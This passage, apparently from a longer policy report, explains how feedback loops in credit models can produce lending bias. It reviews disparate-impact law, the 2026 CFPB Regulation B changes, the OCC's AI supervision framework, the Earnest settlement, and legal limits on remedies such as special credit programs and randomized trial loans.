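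Bias from a feedback loop usually looks like the third row. The lender does not record who belongs to G, and the error began with bad luck, so a plaintiff would struggle to prove intent. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* lists feedback loops among the sources of bias that disparate-impact law can expose when disparate-treatment law usually can't help.

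A hiring case shows how the two theories can lead to different results. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through screening software made by Workday and got none of them. The Leadership Conference reports that in July 2024 a federal judge dismissed his disparate-treatment claim because it lacked signs of intent to discriminate, but let his disparate-impact claims proceed. The ruling did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

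A disparate-impact case typically has three steps. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes an unequal result. The defendant can reply that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would meet the need with less harm.

At the second step, the lender can point to P's poor repayment record, and a plaintiff could answer that ten loans prove very little. At the third step, the plaintiff could propose a model that pulls estimates based on few records toward the overall average. With that model, the lender would have continued to make loans in P.

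Lenders and their critics can disagree about how much accuracy a lender should give up to use a less discriminatory model. After an advocacy group accused Upstart of racial discrimination in student lending, the company appointed the law firm Relman Colfax to monitor its model. According to the Leadership Conference, the monitor found no proxies for race, but found that the model approved Black applicants at lower rates and that less discriminatory versions existed. Upstart declined to adopt them because they predicted repayment less accurately. The monitor considered the loss "so small as to not be meaningful". Such a comparison can favor the existing model if the lender measures accuracy only on people it approved.

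### What changed for credit in 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the main US law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets it through Regulation B, which for decades referred to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April and effective July 21, removed those references.

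The bureau concluded that ECOA does not cover unintentional impact because it reads the words "on the basis of" as not referring to the effects of an action (KPMG, 2026). According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the bureau had not taken this position in nearly 50 years, and most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the proposal.

The rule did not change the statute, and according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law. An applicant from P could therefore still bring a disparate-impact claim under ECOA, but the bureau's interpretation would be against it.

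Other laws still allow disparate impact claims. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main employment discrimination law, in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognized it under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, in 2015. Some states have their own laws allowing these claims. Protection is weakest for personal, car and small-business loans in states without such a law.

Federal supervision of banks narrowed even earlier. In July 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) stopped examining national banks for disparate impact. It still looks for disparate treatment, using mortgage data among other evidence (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). An examiner who looked only for intentional discrimination would have little reason to question the refusals in P.

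### Massachusetts and Earnest

State enforcement has come closer to addressing systems that learn from past decisions. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to a $2.5 million settlement with the Massachusetts attorney general. According to the Leadership Conference, the state alleged that Earnest's AI was more likely to refuse Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones, or to offer them worse terms. The state claimed disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and state law.

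The state also faulted Earnest for not testing its models for disparate impact and for "training its models based on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions". The second allegation concerns inherited bias, like that of the established bank whose model copied its loan officers. But the same objection could apply to a lender that trains each new model on the previous model's decisions.

Earnest agreed to test for disparate impact from then on. Repeated testing can catch a gap that appears only after several rounds of retraining, provided the tests cover refused applicants. The case settled, so no court ruled on the state's theory. A similar case today would probably rest more heavily on state law, since the CFPB now rejects the part of that theory based on ECOA.

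### What the OCC tells its examiners about AI

In April 2026, the OCC and two other banking agencies issued new principles for managing the risks of models (OCC, 2026). They also withdrew older documents, including 1997 guidance on credit scoring that had an appendix on compliance. The new principles exclude generative and agentic AI (American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, 2026).

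On November 4, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners. The title refers to the technology that the government previously called artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. A conventional credit model that a bank retrains every year therefore falls mainly under the April principles, while a language-model agent with a memory falls mainly under the November framework.

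The November framework touches on feedback loops without setting rules about them. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the relevant parts:

- A bank may assess each use before deployment and again when material changes occur.
- It may adapt its checks to how fast a system changes, including when the system relies on continuously updated models.
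- It may consider new data that the system creates, such as outputs and feedback, as well as the data it receives.

The framework says "may" and creates no enforceable requirements. Reassessing systems after a material change could also miss an agent that learns gradually, because no single note in its memory would count as material, even though a year of notes could change whom it approves.

According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the compliance part of the framework covers fair lending in general terms. It states that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations but can make violations harder to detect and outcomes harder to explain. Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued on November 23 that this approach leaves banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect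 loan applicants* (2026) reports the nonprofit's complaint that the framework does not address models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason.

Better Markets also objects that the framework does not make boards and senior managers ultimately responsible for AI risks, and that it is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. The second objection has some basis. The OCC (2026) tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category and does not require banks to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they accept, yet Morrison Foerster's summary includes the suggestion that boards may set such a limit.

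The NJTODAY.NEWS article, which relies on material from Better Markets, includes no reply from the OCC. The agency's list of bulletins up to December 2 shows no revision of the framework.

Better Markets wants lenders to explain every adverse credit decision made with AI. ECOA already requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, but a reason can be accurate without revealing a feedback loop. The lender could tell an applicant from P that it refused her because of the neighborhood's repayment record, without telling her that the record consists of ten old loans. Independent audits, which Better Markets also proposes, would be more likely to uncover this.

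### When the law gets in the way of a remedy

A lender needs to know which group each applicant belongs to in order to find a gap between groups. Regulation B generally forbids US lenders from asking about race or sex in non-mortgage lending, with exceptions such as certain self-tests. EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion and health. The AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the 2026 amendments extended the legal basis for this, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

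Being allowed to measure a gap between groups does not entitle a company to close it by treating the groups differently. Komiyama and Noda's hiring subsidy and the SELLF lending algorithm both depend on group membership. A US lender that used either method with groups defined by race or sex would risk a claim of disparate treatment.

Until 2026, lenders had a partial way around this through special purpose credit programs, which Regulation B let them set up to offer loans to people whom ordinary lending serves badly. The earlier version allowed programs based on race, color, national origin or sex in some circumstances (OCC, 2026). The April rule bars for-profit lenders from using certain protected traits in this way (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) concludes that such lenders can now offer almost no programs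 of this kind. In August, the OCC withdrew a statement that had reassured banks about these programs.

A lender could instead explore wherever it has few records, regardless of who lives there. Having only ten loans from P is a neutral reason to make more, and applicants there would benefit whether or not they belong to G. The lender's legal position would be weaker if it had chosen P because of who lives there. A neutral method may achieve less, however, as Li and colleagues found when they removed race, ethnicity and gender from their hiring algorithm's data.

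Random approval raises a different problem, because two applicants with identical records can get opposite answers. ECOA forbids discrimination based on protected traits, and a fair lottery ignores them. But examiners and plaintiffs often look for disparate treatment by comparing similar applicants, and a small lottery can look biased by chance. Suppose 20 people just below the cut-off, ten of them from G, compete for four trial loans. There is a 29% chance that G gets one loan or none. The lender could prevent this by reserving two loans for each group, but then it would be using group membership to decide who gets a loan. It is safer for the lender to record the method and result of every draw, so that it can show that chance produced the difference.

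In the EU, rules meant to protect borrowers from unaffordable debt also limit exploration. Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive allows a lender to grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. A lender could probably defend a trial loan to someone with a predicted 75% chance of repaying. A loan to someone with a predicted 30% chance would be much harder to defend, even if the lender suspected that the prediction was wrong.
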